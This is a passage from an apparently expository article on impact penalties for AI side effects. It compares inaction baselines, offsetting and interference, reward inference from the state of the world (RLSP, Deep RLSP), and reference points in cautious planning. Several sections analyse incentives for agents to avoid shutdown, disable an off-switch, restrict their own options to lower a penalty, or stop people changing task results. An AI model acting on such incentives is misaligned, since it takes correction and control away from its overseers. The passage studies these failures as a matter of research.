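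Both examples are theoretical. None of the test worlds in the 2020 paper contains an action that causes a delayed harm the agent could still prevent. One worked case is enough to prove that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how often real tasks would have this form.

### Undoing and cleaning up

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both examples of offsetting. The stepwise baseline rewards neither, because it treats the result of each action as the new default. This protects the rescued vase but also removes any reason to shut the door. Vika describes this as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to offset.

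The starting-state baseline escapes the tradeoff, but at the price of interference. Each of the three baselines fails one of three simple cases:

| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Rescued vase | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it away | keeps it | closes it |
| Initial inaction | leaves it | smashes it, under most deviation measures | closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves it | keeps it | leaves it open |

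According to Lindner and colleagues, undoing an effect is desirable when the agent caused it only as a means to the task, like opening the door, and undesirable when it is a consequence of completing the task, like the vase being in one piece. They also explain why even a small penalty for differing from the baseline is enough to make the agent undo such consequences. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, and leave most of the consequences unrewarded, though these are often the reason anyone wanted the task done.

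The problem grows with the importance of the task. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan raised the case of an agent that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, all of which differs from the world without the agent. He worried that such an agent might technically deliver the cure but in a form that nobody could use. Krakovna agreed that it is difficult to specify all the good effects of achieving a goal, and that they can be hard to separate from side effects. Filan's other example was an agent that builds a nuclear power plant and should then clean up the pollution.

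Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the goal state causes and could undo everything else. If someone can supply the graph, this rule gives the right answer for the vase, which is intact as a result of getting it off the belt, and for the house, which isn't draughty as a result of being at the store. The power plant is a harder case. If the pollution comes from running the finished plant, it is also a consequence of the goal, so the agent would have to leave it alone along with the electricity. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to extend the rule to tasks without a distinct goal state.

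### Paying for every step the task stays done

Krakovna's own fix was to keep the initial inaction baseline and change the task reward. She told AXRP that one could see preventing bad offsetting as "the reward function's job". The task reward specifies what the agent should do and the impact penalty covers what it should not do, and keeping the vase intact is something the agent should do. The agent would receive 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, instead of a single reward when the vase leaves the belt.

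In the earlier example, the discounted unreachability penalty for the rescued vase was 0.04β per step. Keeping the vase now yields a net reward of 1 − 0.04β per step, which is positive for any β below 25. With a larger β, the agent has no lasting incentive to rescue the vase. This is also a failure, but a designer would notice it sooner than if the agent rescued the vase and then smashed it. The door is unaffected because the reward for shopping doesn't depend on the door being open.

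Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it pursue the rewarded states regardless of side effects. Second, some tasks have no finished state to reward and instead yield rewards at various times. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after completing the task has a reason to avoid being switched off. With γ = 0.99, one point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, which the agent would lose at shutdown, whereas an agent that had already received a single reward would lose nothing.

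The repair in the first objection gives the agent a point for each step the vase is intact, so if the vase's owner later decides to throw it away, the agent has an incentive to stop her. The formal test for interference doesn't cover this case because it leaves out the task reward, and the definition doesn't cover it because it exempts what the agent does for its task. The repair therefore suits tasks whose result people want to last indefinitely. For other tasks, the designer has to write the exceptions into the reward.

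### Restarting the baseline

If the designer can't write such a reward, Vika proposes restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever a task reward arrives. Once the agent has received its reward for the vase, the baseline becomes the world in which it does nothing from then on. The vase is safe in that world, so the agent has no reason to smash it. In the door example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store, so the baseline during the trip is still a world in which the door stays shut, and the agent closes the door as it leaves.

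A summary in the Alignment Newsletter first described the proposal as using the last rewarded state itself as the baseline. Krakovna corrected this, explaining that the inaction rollout begins at the rewarded state and then runs forward. Without the rollout, this would be a starting-state baseline with a later starting point, and the agent would again try to stop everything that happened after its reward.

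The hybrid passes both tests, but only under the conditions she sets. The task reward has to be sparse, with no extra points for partial progress. If a designer tries to speed up learning by giving the agent a point for getting out of the house, the baseline restarts with the door open, and the agent has no more reason to close it than under stepwise inaction. In a task that yields a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and is therefore identical to the stepwise baseline. For the same reason, a designer can't combine the hybrid with the reward for every step on which the vase is intact.

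The agent also needs an inaction rollout at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise it could reach the store and collect its reward before the wind rises, and the broken vase would count as part of the new default. Even with the rollout, the agent would incur only one penalty for the power plant's predicted pollution, when it finished the plant, and would have no reason to clean up afterwards. Krakovna told AXRP that a partly stepwise baseline of this kind felt "a bit hacky".

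Naiff and Goel reach a similar compromise by limiting the comparison to a window of time. The agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps, rather than a single action, and compares it with τ steps of inaction. It then has a reason to close the door within that window but no reason to reverse what it did long ago. They think this may be a desirable middle ground, because people often want short-term undoing, while reversing an old change can do severe harm once others have made decisions based on it. However, if the window is long enough to include both actions, the agent can still rescue the vase and then smash it to offset the rescue. The penalty also doesn't count harm that occurs after the window ends.

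Another penalty lets the agent earn back what it lost. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proved that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, with dₜ for the distance from the baseline at step t, the agent incurs

γ · dₜ₊₁ − dₜ

at each step. Added up with discounting over an episode of T steps that begins at distance zero, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀ · d_T. An agent that opens the door and closes it again has its charge refunded, which is just what the stepwise baseline fails to do. But if the distance is from initial inaction, the refund is also available for smashing the rescued vase before the episode ends. The method solves the door and leaves the vase to the task reward, as Krakovna's recommendation does.

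### Doing without a clock

Initial inaction has a practical drawback, which is that the agent has to know how many steps have passed since it began in order to work out where the sushi would be by now. The stepwise baseline avoids this because it depends only on the previous state, not on the path that led there. This gives it the *Markov property*, which standard reinforcement-learning methods rely on. Vika suggests two ways to give initial inaction the same property.

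One option is to draw a single state at random from the inaction rollout and use it as the baseline throughout. This takes little compute, because the agent only has to predict the outcome of doing nothing. But the baseline may then come from a different time step than the agent's current state, and initial inaction was safe in the sushi world because the two steps matched. If the drawn state comes from an early step, the dish is still on the belt in the baseline, so the customer's meal counts as a loss again.

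The other is to compute one penalty at the start, by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. When a reader asked how a penalty on a whole plan could make learning easier, Krakovna answered that the agent could pick a random number N, simulate N steps of its plan and N steps of inaction, and compare the resulting states. This compares the states at the same time step but requires a complete model of the environment. For agents that lack one, she recommended the single random state.

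For the stepwise baseline, Lindner and colleagues make the related suggestion that the rollout after the agent's action follow the agent's actual policy instead of inaction. An agent that plans to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But if the agent plans again once it is outside, the open door is already part of the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for the broken vase, while closing the door still takes time. It would then do better to leave the door open, abandoning the plan that exempted it from the penalty. A single penalty at the start has the same weakness, unless something holds the agent to its original plan.

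### Armstrong's robot

Armstrong argued that the stepwise baseline makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time in another way, because the agent can gain by restricting its own later choices. His example is a robot on a grid with two buttons, which gets a reward of r for stepping on the blue one. Its attainable utility penalty uses a single auxiliary reward of p for stepping on the red one, though the robot's own reward doesn't depend on the red button. From n steps away, the attainable auxiliary reward is pγⁿ, so a move that changes the distance from n to m incurs a penalty of p · |γⁿ − γᵐ|.

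The robot starts seven steps from the red button. A short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three steps of the red one. A long route takes 46 steps and leads far away from it. Armstrong adds a third option. As a free action, the robot can make itself unable to move south for more than 30 turns, and the red button lies to the south. It incurs one penalty for this. After that the red button is equally out of reach from everywhere along its route, so walking costs nothing more. With r = 3, p = 1, γ = 0.8 and a restriction of 31 turns, the totals are:

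| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 3γ⁸ = 0.50 | 2(γ³ − γ⁷) = 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Long route | 3γ⁴⁶ ≈ 0 | 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) = 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Give up moving south, then short route | 3γ⁸ = 0.50 | γ⁷ − γ³⁴ = 0.21 | 0.29 |

The robot gives up an action it would never have taken, because the penalty depends on what it could do. This incentive doesn't always arise. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses only 0.08 to penalties on the short route but would lose 0.22 by restricting itself, so it walks to the blue button. But where the incentive exists, the agent will accept a loss to limit itself, and someone else could exploit that.

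The example doesn't favour initial inaction. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2020) traces the inconsistency to a deviation measure that depends on the best the agent could achieve with the actions it has, rather than to the baseline resetting at every step. If the measure doesn't depend on the agent's available actions, a stepwise penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the present state and the one before, and the agent has no reason to restrict itself. If the measure does depend on them, as attainable utility and relative reachability do, the agent can also lower its penalty under the other baselines by restricting itself. Under initial inaction, the imaginary robot stays seven steps from the red button for ever, and the real one can lower its penalty by ensuring that it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

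A reader replied to Stuart_Armstrong that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. If something outside the robot calculates it as though the robot could still move south, the robot gains nothing from the restriction. That seems right for the example, although it only works if the robot can't influence whatever calculates the penalty. Armstrong's argument is therefore a problem for the deviation measure, and it gives designers no reason to prefer one inaction baseline to the other.

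### Comparing with the present state

In the comments on Vika's post, a reader asked why the agent at the red light could not simply compare both braking and driving on with the *current* state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Killing someone should then count as a much larger change than slowing down. The same comparison would favour closing the door, because the vase is still standing when the agent steps outside.

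Turner replied that he liked this baseline a lot and often came back to it, but that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. While the agent is running and can prevent its shutdown, that ability is part of the current state. Letting people switch it off would remove nearly everything it could otherwise achieve, so the penalty would be very large. In the earlier off-switch example, the agent would lose about 250 points by submitting to shutdown and almost none by disabling the switch. A stepwise comparison with long enough rollouts gives the reverse.

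The agent goes wrong in the sushi example for the same reason. Comparing with the current state amounts to resetting a starting-state baseline at every step, and it penalises the agent for allowing any change that other people are about to make, including turning the agent off.

Turner also suggested keeping the stepwise comparison but replacing the no-op with a simple trained policy that represents what should normally happen. If the default driver stops at red lights, running a light counts as a departure from the default, and braking incurs no penalty. Designers would first have to decide what a driver should normally do, and Krakovna had chosen inaction as the default partly to spare them that decision.

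## The case for inferring preferences instead of fixing a baseline

Other researchers think an agent needs to learn from evidence how things ought to go. They object that an impact penalty counts good and bad effects alike. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of a robot asked for coffee. A penalised robot might buy a cup instead of making one, because making coffee affects the water and the coffee machine. The designer can lower the weight of the penalty until the robot will use the machine, but then the robot also has less reason not to break it. A robot that knows what its owner wants does not face this tradeoff, because it can tell that she would accept using up some water but not a broken machine.

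*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that doing nothing looks like a safe default because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, an idea familiar from *Concrete Problems*. If so, the arrangement contains evidence about which changes people would dislike. An agent that uses this evidence can avoid harmful side effects and still cause welcome ones.

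### Value-free, safe and useful at once

Rohin Shah, who worked on both of these publications, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter in March 2019 that he thought it was hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful all at once. An objective measure does not depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophe, and a useful one still lets the agent do things people want. He expected that making a measure both objective and safe would make the agent much less useful.

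A deviation measure with no information about values can depend only on the size or kind of a change. Curing a common disease alters more lives than many disasters do, so a penalty weight high enough to rule out those disasters may also rule out the cure. Shah expected this but did not prove it. A good deviation measure might separate the two cases. Relative reachability is one attempt, since disasters tend to close off more options than cures do.

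According to another answer in the thread, any computer that does something important gives off heat, which changes later weather. It also changes when people do things, so they meet different people and have different children. To ignore such effects, an impact measure would have to describe the world in nearly the terms people use to judge it. Finding that description may take as much human input as learning what people value, and a designer who had it could teach the agent those values and drop the penalty.

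Krakovna accepted part of this. She conceded on AXRP that a useful measure probably depends on human values, and credited Shah with the point. But she wrote in the thread that freedom from values did not seem very important in itself. She thought it mattered more that designing the measure be easier than solving the general problem of learning human values. Her example of a measure that plausibly meets this condition came from Shah and his colleagues.

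### Simulating the past

The algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) treats the state in which a robot finds the world as the result of a person's choices. Suppose a robot enters a room with a vase in the middle, where Alice has been walking about. If she were indifferent to the vase, she would probably have broken it at some point, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. The vase is intact, so the robot can infer, without being told, that she probably wants it that way.

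Shah and colleagues describe each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = θ · f(s), and the robot has to find the weights θ. It starts with the list of features and a complete model of how actions change the world. The method has five steps:

1. The robot assumes that Alice acted for T steps, beginning in some earlier state and ending in the state s₀ that it now observes.
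2. It assumes that she chose well but not perfectly. The probability of each action grows exponentially with the total reward she could expect after it. She therefore chooses almost at random between actions of similar value and nearly always avoids one that is much worse.
3. The robot did not see what she did, so for any given θ it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀.
4. It searches for the θ that makes s₀ most probable. It starts from a guess and repeatedly raises the weights of features that are more common in the likely pasts than they would be if Alice were acting on the current guess. It lowers the weights of features that are less common.
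5. It adds the result to the reward that the designer specified and plans with the sum, θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where λ sets how much the specified reward counts.

The sum in the third step is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(earlier state) · Π π(a | s; θ) · P(s′ | s, a)

where Σ runs over all pasts that end in s₀ and Π over the steps of one past. Alice's policy is π, and P is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′.

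A small case shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose Alice has crossed the room n times, each time choosing between two equally long routes, one of which leads through the spot where the vase stands. To keep the arithmetic short, count the vase only once, at the end, and let w be the value that a broken vase has for her. Of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of routes, only one leaves the vase intact, so

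P(intact | w) = 1 / (1 + (2ⁿ − 1) · eʷ)

| Value of a broken vase, w | Intact after 1 crossing | Intact after 10 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If Alice hates breakage (w = −10), an intact vase is only twice as likely after one crossing as it would be if she didn't care, but nearly a thousand times as likely after ten. The probability of an intact vase keeps rising as w falls, so the evidence alone would lower the estimate of w without limit. Shah and colleagues use a bell-curve prior, which pulls the estimate towards zero if it is centred there. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate settles at −0.4 after one crossing and at about −1.0 after ten.

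RLSP thus produces a single best guess at Alice's reward, which the robot treats as certain. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that samples from the reward posterior, but it was slower and noisier, and they used only the mean of the samples. They suggested that the full posterior could later support risk-averse planning or help the robot choose what to ask Alice.

### Five test worlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds to show what the method can and cannot do. In most of them the specified reward leaves out something that Alice cares about. They compared RLSP with three other agents, and tuned λ, the tradeoff between the task and everything else, for each of them:

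- The *specified-reward* agent plans for the designer's reward and nothing else.
- The *deviation* agent also pays a penalty for any difference between the current features and those at the start, ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖. This is a starting-state baseline.
- The *reachability* agent pays an undiscounted relative reachability penalty for losses, compared with doing nothing.

In the room with the vase, the robot has to reach a purple door, and the vase stands on the shortest path. The specified-reward agent breaks the vase, and the other three agents go around it.

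A second world adds a toy train, which runs along a fixed track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation agent immediately breaks the train, because doing so stops its position from changing. RLSP assigns a negative weight to broken trains and no weight to the train's position, which doesn't help explain Alice's behaviour, so its robot leaves the train running. The reachability agent also leaves it running, because breaking it would be irreversible.

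The apple world has three apple trees and a basket. The basket was empty in the earlier state and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, so the robot harvests more. The deviation agent does nothing, and the reachability agent doesn't harvest either.

The case for inference is clearest in the world with batteries. The train can't break in this version, but it stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. The earlier state had two spare batteries, and one is left. Alice wants the train to run and the robot to be at the purple door. The specified reward includes both wishes in the easy variant but only the door in the hard one. Both penalised agents treat using the last battery as a side effect. They keep the train going in the easy variant only if the penalty is small,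 and they let it stop in the hard one. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes the two explanations. With RLSP, the robot delivers the battery in both variants.

RLSP fails in the last world, where the vase is on the robot's way to its goal but far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about vases, so the intact vase is not evidence of her preferences. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero and the robot breaks this one, while both penalised agents avoid breaking it.

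| World | Specified reward | Deviation | Reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | breaks vase | spares vase | spares vase | spares vase |
| Toy train | fails | breaks train | spares train | spares train |
| Apples | arbitrary | does nothing | no harvest | harvests |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | train stops | train stops | train stops | succeeds |
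| Far-away vase | breaks vase | spares vase | spares vase | breaks vase |

Two of these successes, with the apples and the hard variant of the batteries, require the robot to do something the designer never asked for. An impact penalty cannot produce such behavior, because it is meant to hold an agent back. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether the behavior is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice sets. On side effects alone, RLSP does better than the reachability penalty with the batteries and worse with the far-away vase.

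### What the robot has to assume about the past

In these tests the robot knew the earlier state, which a real robot usually would not, so Shah and colleagues repeated them with a robot that considered every earlier state equally likely. The inferred weights changed somewhat. The penalty for broken vases shrank, because in many of the possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break one. The value of apples in the basket also shrank, since she might have started with one or two there. RLSP had also mistakenly inferred a preference for carpets, because Alice crossed them in most of the few pasts it considered, and this preference disappeared. The robot still harvested the apples and delivered the battery.

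The robot also began to spare the far-away vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to her own goal leads through the vase, so finding it intact was now evidence that she cared about not breaking it. The robot behaved better when it knew less about the past, but whether it spares the vase depends on where the designer assumes Alice was before the robot arrived. The two impact penalties protect the vase without any such assumption.

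The designer also has to choose T. If T is too small, the robot assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, which could have served many different goals, and it learns little about her reward. If T is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived a hundred steps is stronger evidence than one that has survived ten. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps can't have wanted apples much. With the batteries, a T of 100 implies that Alice waited until the 98th step to put one in the train, and hardly any reward would explain that. Even with the wrong T, the robot did no worse than with the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this may be true only in their gridworlds, because people in the real world make long plans and a robot may see only part of them.

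RLSP also needs a correct account of what happens by itself, as an inaction baseline does. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that a dusty vase reveals little about Alice, since vases gather dust under almost any reward she might have. A robot whose model left out dust would have to conclude that she had put the dust there on purpose. An impact penalty uses a comparison with the world as it would be without the agent's own actions, while RLSP uses one with the world as it would be if Alice had made no effort. The comparison therefore concerns Alice's past rather than the robot's future, and the designer has to supply T, a prior over earlier states, and a model of how the world changes, instead of picking a single state to compare with.

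### Would it take the sushi?

In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues objected that RLSP uses the starting state as a baseline. For that reason, they wrote, "we would expect it to produce interference behavior in dynamic environments". They also thought the method was not yet general, because someone has to write down the features.

Shah and colleagues themselves give some support for this prediction when they point out that the inferred reward is very likely to give s₀ the highest value of any state, because RLSP assumes that Alice was aiming for the state she ended up in. With that reward alone, a robot would probably do nothing as long as the world stayed still, but it could have a reason to stop someone else who was about to change the world.

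The toy train example counts against the prediction. The train moves, and the agent with an explicit starting-state baseline breaks it, but RLSP does not. In the battery world, the baseline agent keeps the last battery, while RLSP uses it up. Inferring a reward from the starting state is therefore different from penalising every departure from that state.

Still, the train is a weak test of interference. It follows a fixed track, no second person is involved, and its movement destroys nothing if it comes round again. Even undiscounted relative reachability with the starting-state baseline, which makes an agent take the customer's sushi, should leave such a train alone, because the agent can get back to every earlier position by waiting. None of the five worlds contains an irreversible change that a person makes after the robot has started work, as happens in the sushi restaurant.

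RLSP's behavior in the restaurant would depend on what the robot finds there. Suppose a chef has just made a dish and put it on the belt. Because that took effort and RLSP treats the present state as the end of her plan, it would tend to infer that she values an uneaten dish on the belt. The robot would then have a reason to keep the customer from eating the dish. Similarly, in the apple world, a positive weight on apples in the basket gives the robot a reason to harvest more, but also to stop Alice's children from taking one.

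If the robot instead finds a pile of empty plates beside a customer, it could infer the opposite. Like the missing battery, the plates would be evidence that people here use things up on purpose. RLSP might then leave the dish alone, and for a better reason than an inaction baseline could provide. Krakovna's sushi world can't show which inference RLSP would make, because nobody has acted in it before the agent arrives, so RLSP would have no past to learn from. Her prediction is therefore plausible when the robot interrupts a plan halfway, but less so when the room already shows how such plans end.

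The two sides are closer than the word "baseline" makes them sound. In the forum thread, Krakovna praised RLSP for learning "what is effectively an impact measure" with no human input.

### Learned features and a returning no-op

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for hand-written features. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns them from recorded interactions. It also avoids adding up every possible past, which is feasible only in small worlds. Instead, it simulates a past backwards from s₀ with two learned models. One predicts the action that led to a state, and the other predicts the state in which Alice took that action. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, using the policy that the current θ implies. It shifts θ towards the features of the backward run and away from those of the forward run.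 If the current θ implies that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward run but is intact in the backward one, so the weight on broken vases falls.

Deep RLSP is also much less sensitive to T. The backward models learn from many kinds of recorded behaviour and use no information about where Alice began, so T can start at 1 and grow during training. The drawback is that the algorithm could settle on the trivial explanation that Alice did nothing and the earlier state was the same as the present one, although Lindner and colleagues did not see this in their experiments.

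They also tested a simpler agent that ignores the past and tries to keep the features similar to those of the observed state, which amounts to another starting-state baseline. In the gridworlds, where both methods used hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved as desired wherever the original algorithm had, and the simpler agent failed in several worlds. The results with simulated robots were mixed. Given one snapshot of a balanced pendulum, Deep RLSP scored 303 and the simpler agent 6, against 1,000 for the policy that produced the snapshot. Given one snapshot of a robot "cheetah" running backwards, Deep RLSP scored 5,730 and the simpler agent 12,443. The snapshot includes the speed of every joint, so it seems to specify the task well enough without reasoning about the past.

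These experiments measured how well the method learns skills and did not test for interference. Lindner and colleagues still assumed that a single person produced the observed state. In reality, many people shape it together, each constrained by the others, and the researchers expect such settings to need new algorithms. The restaurant is one of these settings, since the chef and the customer want different things from the same dish.

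A different follow-up changed the last step of RLSP, in which the robot adds the inferred reward to the specified one. The two can conflict, and Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, turned them into a distribution over rewards instead. Until it knows more, their agent should keep its ability to pursue any reward in that distribution. To achieve this they adapted attainable utility preservation, taking the average over the rewards r in the distribution:

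Impact(s, a) = E_r[ max( Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0 ) ]

The agent subtracts this amount only when it chooses its next action, not from the reward it plans with. It can therefore begin a plan that will have large effects and pause at the step that would close off an option. In one test, a kitchen contains a cake and some flour. RLSP infers a small positive value for cakes, about 0.1, and the specified reward also favours cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried seven ways of combining the rewards, and with six of them the agent used the flour to make another cake instead of saving it for toast or pasta.

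The formula is a loss-only deviation measure with the stepwise inaction baseline, so an agent that infers its reward here also compares each action with doing nothing. The goals it protects come from evidence about people, whereas Turner's version draws them at random.

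## The case that cautious planning hides a reference point

Turner and colleagues explicitly included the no-op in the formula for attainable utility preservation. *Inverse Reward Design* has no such term and doesn't require anyone to work out what the world would be like without the robot. Its robot avoids the lava because Alice's written reward leaves the value of lava uncertain and the robot plans for the worst case.

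In the appendix to the same paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that worst-case planning may give poor results unless the designer first chooses something to compare rewards with. "Rewards need a reference point", they write. If they are right, a designer who replaces the impact penalty with reward inference and cautious planning still has to choose a baseline, now as part of the planning rule.

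### Constants in averages and minimums

If every plan open to a person became worth 100 points more to her, she would make the same choices. Her behaviour can therefore show how much better one plan is than another, but not what either is worth on its own. An agent that infers her reward from her behaviour learns it only up to an added constant.

With a single reward the constant does no harm. With several candidate rewards, each candidate Rᵢ can have a constant cᵢ of its own. An expected-reward planner can ignore them, because

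mean of (Rᵢ(ξ) + cᵢ) = mean of Rᵢ(ξ) + mean of cᵢ

and the last term is the same for every plan ξ. The minimum of Rᵢ(ξ) + cᵢ does not split up like this. Changing the constants can change which candidate is the worst one for a given plan, and so which plan has the best worst case.

Take a robot that can stay or go, with two equally probable candidate rewards:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst case | Average |
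|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw numbers:** stay | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| go | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| **Staying set to zero:** stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go | 10 | −3 | −3 | 3.5 |
| **Going set to zero:** stay | −10 | 3 | −10 | −3.5 |
| go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case planner using the raw numbers goes, because the worst outcome is 1 for going and 0 for staying. If the designer sets the value of staying to zero under each reward, by subtracting 4 from both values under reward 2, the planner stays, because the worst outcome is now −3 for going and 0 for staying. If the designer sets the value of going to zero instead, the planner goes. The average value of going is 3.5 points higher than that of staying in all three versions. The gap between the two options under each reward is also the same in all three, so the designer could not learn which version is right by observing the person's choices.

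Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in general, when one of two options has value zero under every candidate reward function, a worst-case planner picks it unless the other option is better under every candidate. As the posterior widens, the other option meets that condition less often, and the robot's behavior depends more on which option is set to zero.

In their model, the constants come from how the designer describes the world. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of the features φ, with its own weights w. If the designer shifts the features by a fixed amount φ₀, each candidate gains w · φ₀, which differs between candidates. They proved that such a shift in the training world leaves the reward posterior unchanged. The robot therefore cannot infer the missing zero from the written reward, however well it interprets that reward.

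### The three reference points in *Inverse Reward Design*

The appendix considers three ways to fill the gap. In each, the robot picks the plan with the largest value of

minimum over i of [ wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ ]

and the options differ in the amount cᵢ that the planner subtracts:

- **Initial state:** cᵢ is the value of the state in which the robot starts. When the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to.
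- **Training features:** cᵢ is the value of the average features that the robot would have produced by following the written reward in the training world. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce those features.
- **Normaliser:** cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ, taken over all possible trajectories. This roughly adjusts for how much reward is available under candidate i. The robot has no particular behaviour to fall back on and looks for a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate.

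The choice of reference point can change whether a cautious robot crosses lava. Suppose crossing is worth −10, 0 or +10, depending on the candidate reward, and the detour on dirt loses 2 points under every candidate. A robot that starts on dirt and uses the initial state as its reference has a worst case of −10 for crossing and −2 for the detour, so it takes the detour. It does the same if its reference is the training features, which contain no lava. The normaliser is close to the value of the better route under each candidate, so it is about −2 if lava is bad and about 10 if lava is good. With the normaliser as the reference, the worst case is about −8 for crossing and about −12 for the detour. The robot therefore crosses the lava, because the detour would fall further short of the better route if lava is good than crossing would if lava is bad.

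Now suppose the robot starts on lava, with dirt beside it and no penalty for moving. If the initial state has value zero, staying on the lava is the safe choice and moving to the dirt is a gamble, so the robot stays.

| Reference point | Starts on dirt, shortcut across lava | Starts on lava, dirt beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | goes round | stays on the lava |
| Training features | goes round | moves to the dirt |
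| Normaliser | crosses | no preference |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three before their main experiments, in gridworlds with grass, dirt, a target and, at test time, lava. The training features performed best. They believe this is because the training and test worlds were so alike. Even with lava on the test maps, the robot could usually find a route similar to those available in training. In their main experiments lava covered only 5% of the test map, so there was usually plenty of familiar ground. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation and left the question to future work.

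In that comparison, the reference point mattered less than whether the planner looked for one worst reward for the whole trajectory or a separate worst reward at every step. Suppose one candidate reward values lava at −10 and swamp at +10, and another does the reverse. A route across one square of each has a worst case of 0 if a single reward must apply throughout, but −20 if the planner can switch rewards between squares. Choosing the worst reward at every step was substantially more robust. The paper tentatively attributes this to its limited sample of candidate rewards. When one reward must apply to the whole trajectory, the worst case includes a penalty for every terrain only if a single candidate in the sample penalizes them all.

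The choice of training features also explains a limitation noted in the paper. The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. Because the reference point contains only grass, dirt and the target, the robot treats anything new as a risk. Using the normaliser instead would make it less wary of both the gold and the lava.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) uses a cautious rule without naming a reference point. Its robot learns a weight for each terrain from a few demonstrated drives. If the robot is too uncertain about a terrain, it gives that terrain the lowest weight in a range the designer fixed beforehand. Otherwise it uses the average weight. In a simulated village, the robot completely avoided dangerous terrain in two of three tests. The lowest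 weight acts as the reference point, and the demonstrations do not determine what it should be. If that weight is −1 per square, the robot will cross a square of unknown terrain to save 2 points. If it is −100, the robot will take almost any detour to avoid the square.

### Comparing with a demonstrator

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made the reference point an explicit option. Their method, BROIL, starts from a reward posterior inferred from demonstrations and looks for the policy with the highest

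λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ]

The first term is the average performance over the posterior. The second, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average over the worst few per cent of candidate rewards, which is less extreme than using only the single worst one. With λ = 1 the planner considers only the average over the posterior, and with λ = 0 it is as cautious as the method allows. The designer also has to choose whether ψ measures the policy's return or that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same candidate reward. Brown and colleagues call the second version *baseline regret*.

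They tested both on a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost. A single demonstration suggested that the person preferred white cells, but it did not show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out leads through red. They drew 2,000 candidate rewards from the posterior and set the tail at the worst 5%. With λ = 0, the policy based on plain return took a shortcut through a red cell, while the policy based on baseline regret avoided red altogether. As λ rose, the baseline-regret policy avoided red less, and at λ = 1 the two policies were identical.

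A simplified version with two candidates shows why. The shortcut crosses one red cell and two white ones, the way round crosses six white ones, and the demonstrator crossed four white ones from a different starting point. Under candidate A, crossing a white cell loses 3 points and crossing a red one loses 4. Under candidate B, the losses are 1 and 10.

| | Shortcut | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Return under A | −10 | −18 |
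| Return under B | −12 | −6 |
| **Worst return** | **−12** | −18 |
| Minus demonstrator, A (−12) | 2 | −6 |
| Minus demonstrator, B (−4) | −8 | −2 |
| **Worst difference** | −8 | **−6** |

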